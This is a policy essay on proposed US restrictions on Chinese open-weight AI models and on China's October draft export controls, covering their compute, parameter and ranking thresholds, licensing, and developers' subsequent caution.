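*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms business, saying that developers give away the weights to sell the services around them and create dependence. The comparison is only partly right, because a phone company that buys Huawei equipment needs Huawei for parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Users depend on the developer mainly for the next model. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, its users could keep Qwen, but they would fall further behind the frontier every month.

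Other countries also worry about depending on the United States, especially since the June order on Claude. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend open-weight models, guarantees of access and shared regional computing as hedges against losing access. They warn that open-weight models are "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume, since either the American or the Chinese government could restrict them.

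The security case for a ban is strongest in government and critical infrastructure, where even a small chance of a hidden trigger matters. Moolenaar points out that some risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves. But an American procurement ban would do little to stop criminals from using the models. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

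Some critics argue that free Chinese models take away the revenue American companies need to build the next frontier model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still want to pay for frontier models, and that if they don't, the lost sales are ordinary competition. This slightly overstates the case, since companies might pay for frontier models only for their hardest tasks. But American developers' revenue is still growing quickly, so lost revenue is a weak reason for a ban, which would mostly protect those developers from competition at their customers' expense.

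Those customers would have few good alternatives. Garbarino and Moolenaar themselves found that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. The main American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Just Security, discussing restrictions on open models generally, warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. A ban on Chinese models alone wouldn't have that effect, but it would leave American researchers with fewer models to study. Arditi and colleagues' work on refusals, for example, relied partly on Chinese models.

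Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That requirement is reasonable for American developers, but Washington could enforce it against Chinese developers only through the hosts and buyers it can reach.

Any rule that required a licence to publish or share weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. Weights may be different, because people can't read them the way programmers read code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Procurement bans largely avoid the problem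 because they don't stop anyone from publishing.

### China's draft export controls

China began considering limits on its own models before the American debate peaked. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. That month President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI.

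On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Six would be under an outright ban, including tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The other 17 would need an export licence. They include the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of three conditions:

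- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The core technology includes weights, source code, architecture and training methods. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the American Diffusion Rule, has no immediate effect because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk (2026). If the largest runs grew threefold a year, they would reach the threshold in about a year and a half.

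The parameter threshold already matters because Chinese developers build very large mixture-of-experts models. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the parameter limit. In October ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, from Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba, and expected the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Meituan to exceed that size too.

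The top-ten condition is the vaguest. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or worldwide usage, and the ministries don't name the rankings that count. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with only 284 billion parameters, topped OpenRouter's usage ranking in May and might have needed a licence on that basis alone. The condition depends on a model's rank at the time of export, so a developer could sometimes avoid it by waiting until newer models had pushed its own out of the top ten.

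Separate entries cover training data. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive class, couldn't be exported as a service, and one trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, notes two exceptions for important data, one if it is lawfully public and the other if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several security conditions.

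Foreigners could still use restricted models through a Chinese company's app or API, because the ministry doesn't count this as exporting the technology. Installing such a model on servers abroad would count. AI technology that is already public is exempt, so the rules wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. These details come from Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

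The exemption doesn't clearly protect the first publication of a new model, because its weights aren't yet public. For first publication, the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences, which it describes as immediate approval on filing. If the ministry keeps that promise, open releases could continue almost as before. But developers would have to tell it before each release, and officials could end open releases of the strongest models by delaying or refusing approval, without changing the rules. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts the process is clear in practice and thinks compliance could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

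Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but wants others to know that it can. This seems right, and it gives the American worry about dependence a firmer basis than it had before October.

An interim rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the new catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of any listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The foreign-control requirement follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Akin says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register. Publishing weights for anyone to use could count as licensing them abroad.

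### Since the consultation closed

The public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still treats the changes as proposals, though the firm may have written it earlier. In *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, the state-run Global Times defended the draft as a routine revision that would leave most AI technology free to export.

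Developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights the day after the consultation closed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it earlier in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. If developers leave out the skills instead of training models to refuse, users can't restore those skills just by removing the refusals.

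The draft probably isn't the only reason for this caution. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in August, two months before the announcement, and Alibaba has commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, while the registration rule was in force, even though the model exceeds the parameter limit. MiniMax has promised to release M4's weights, but this will be less informative unless M4 meets one of the three conditions. DeepSeek's V5 should be a better test, because it will probably exceed two trillion parameters and DeepSeek has published the weights of its previous flagships.
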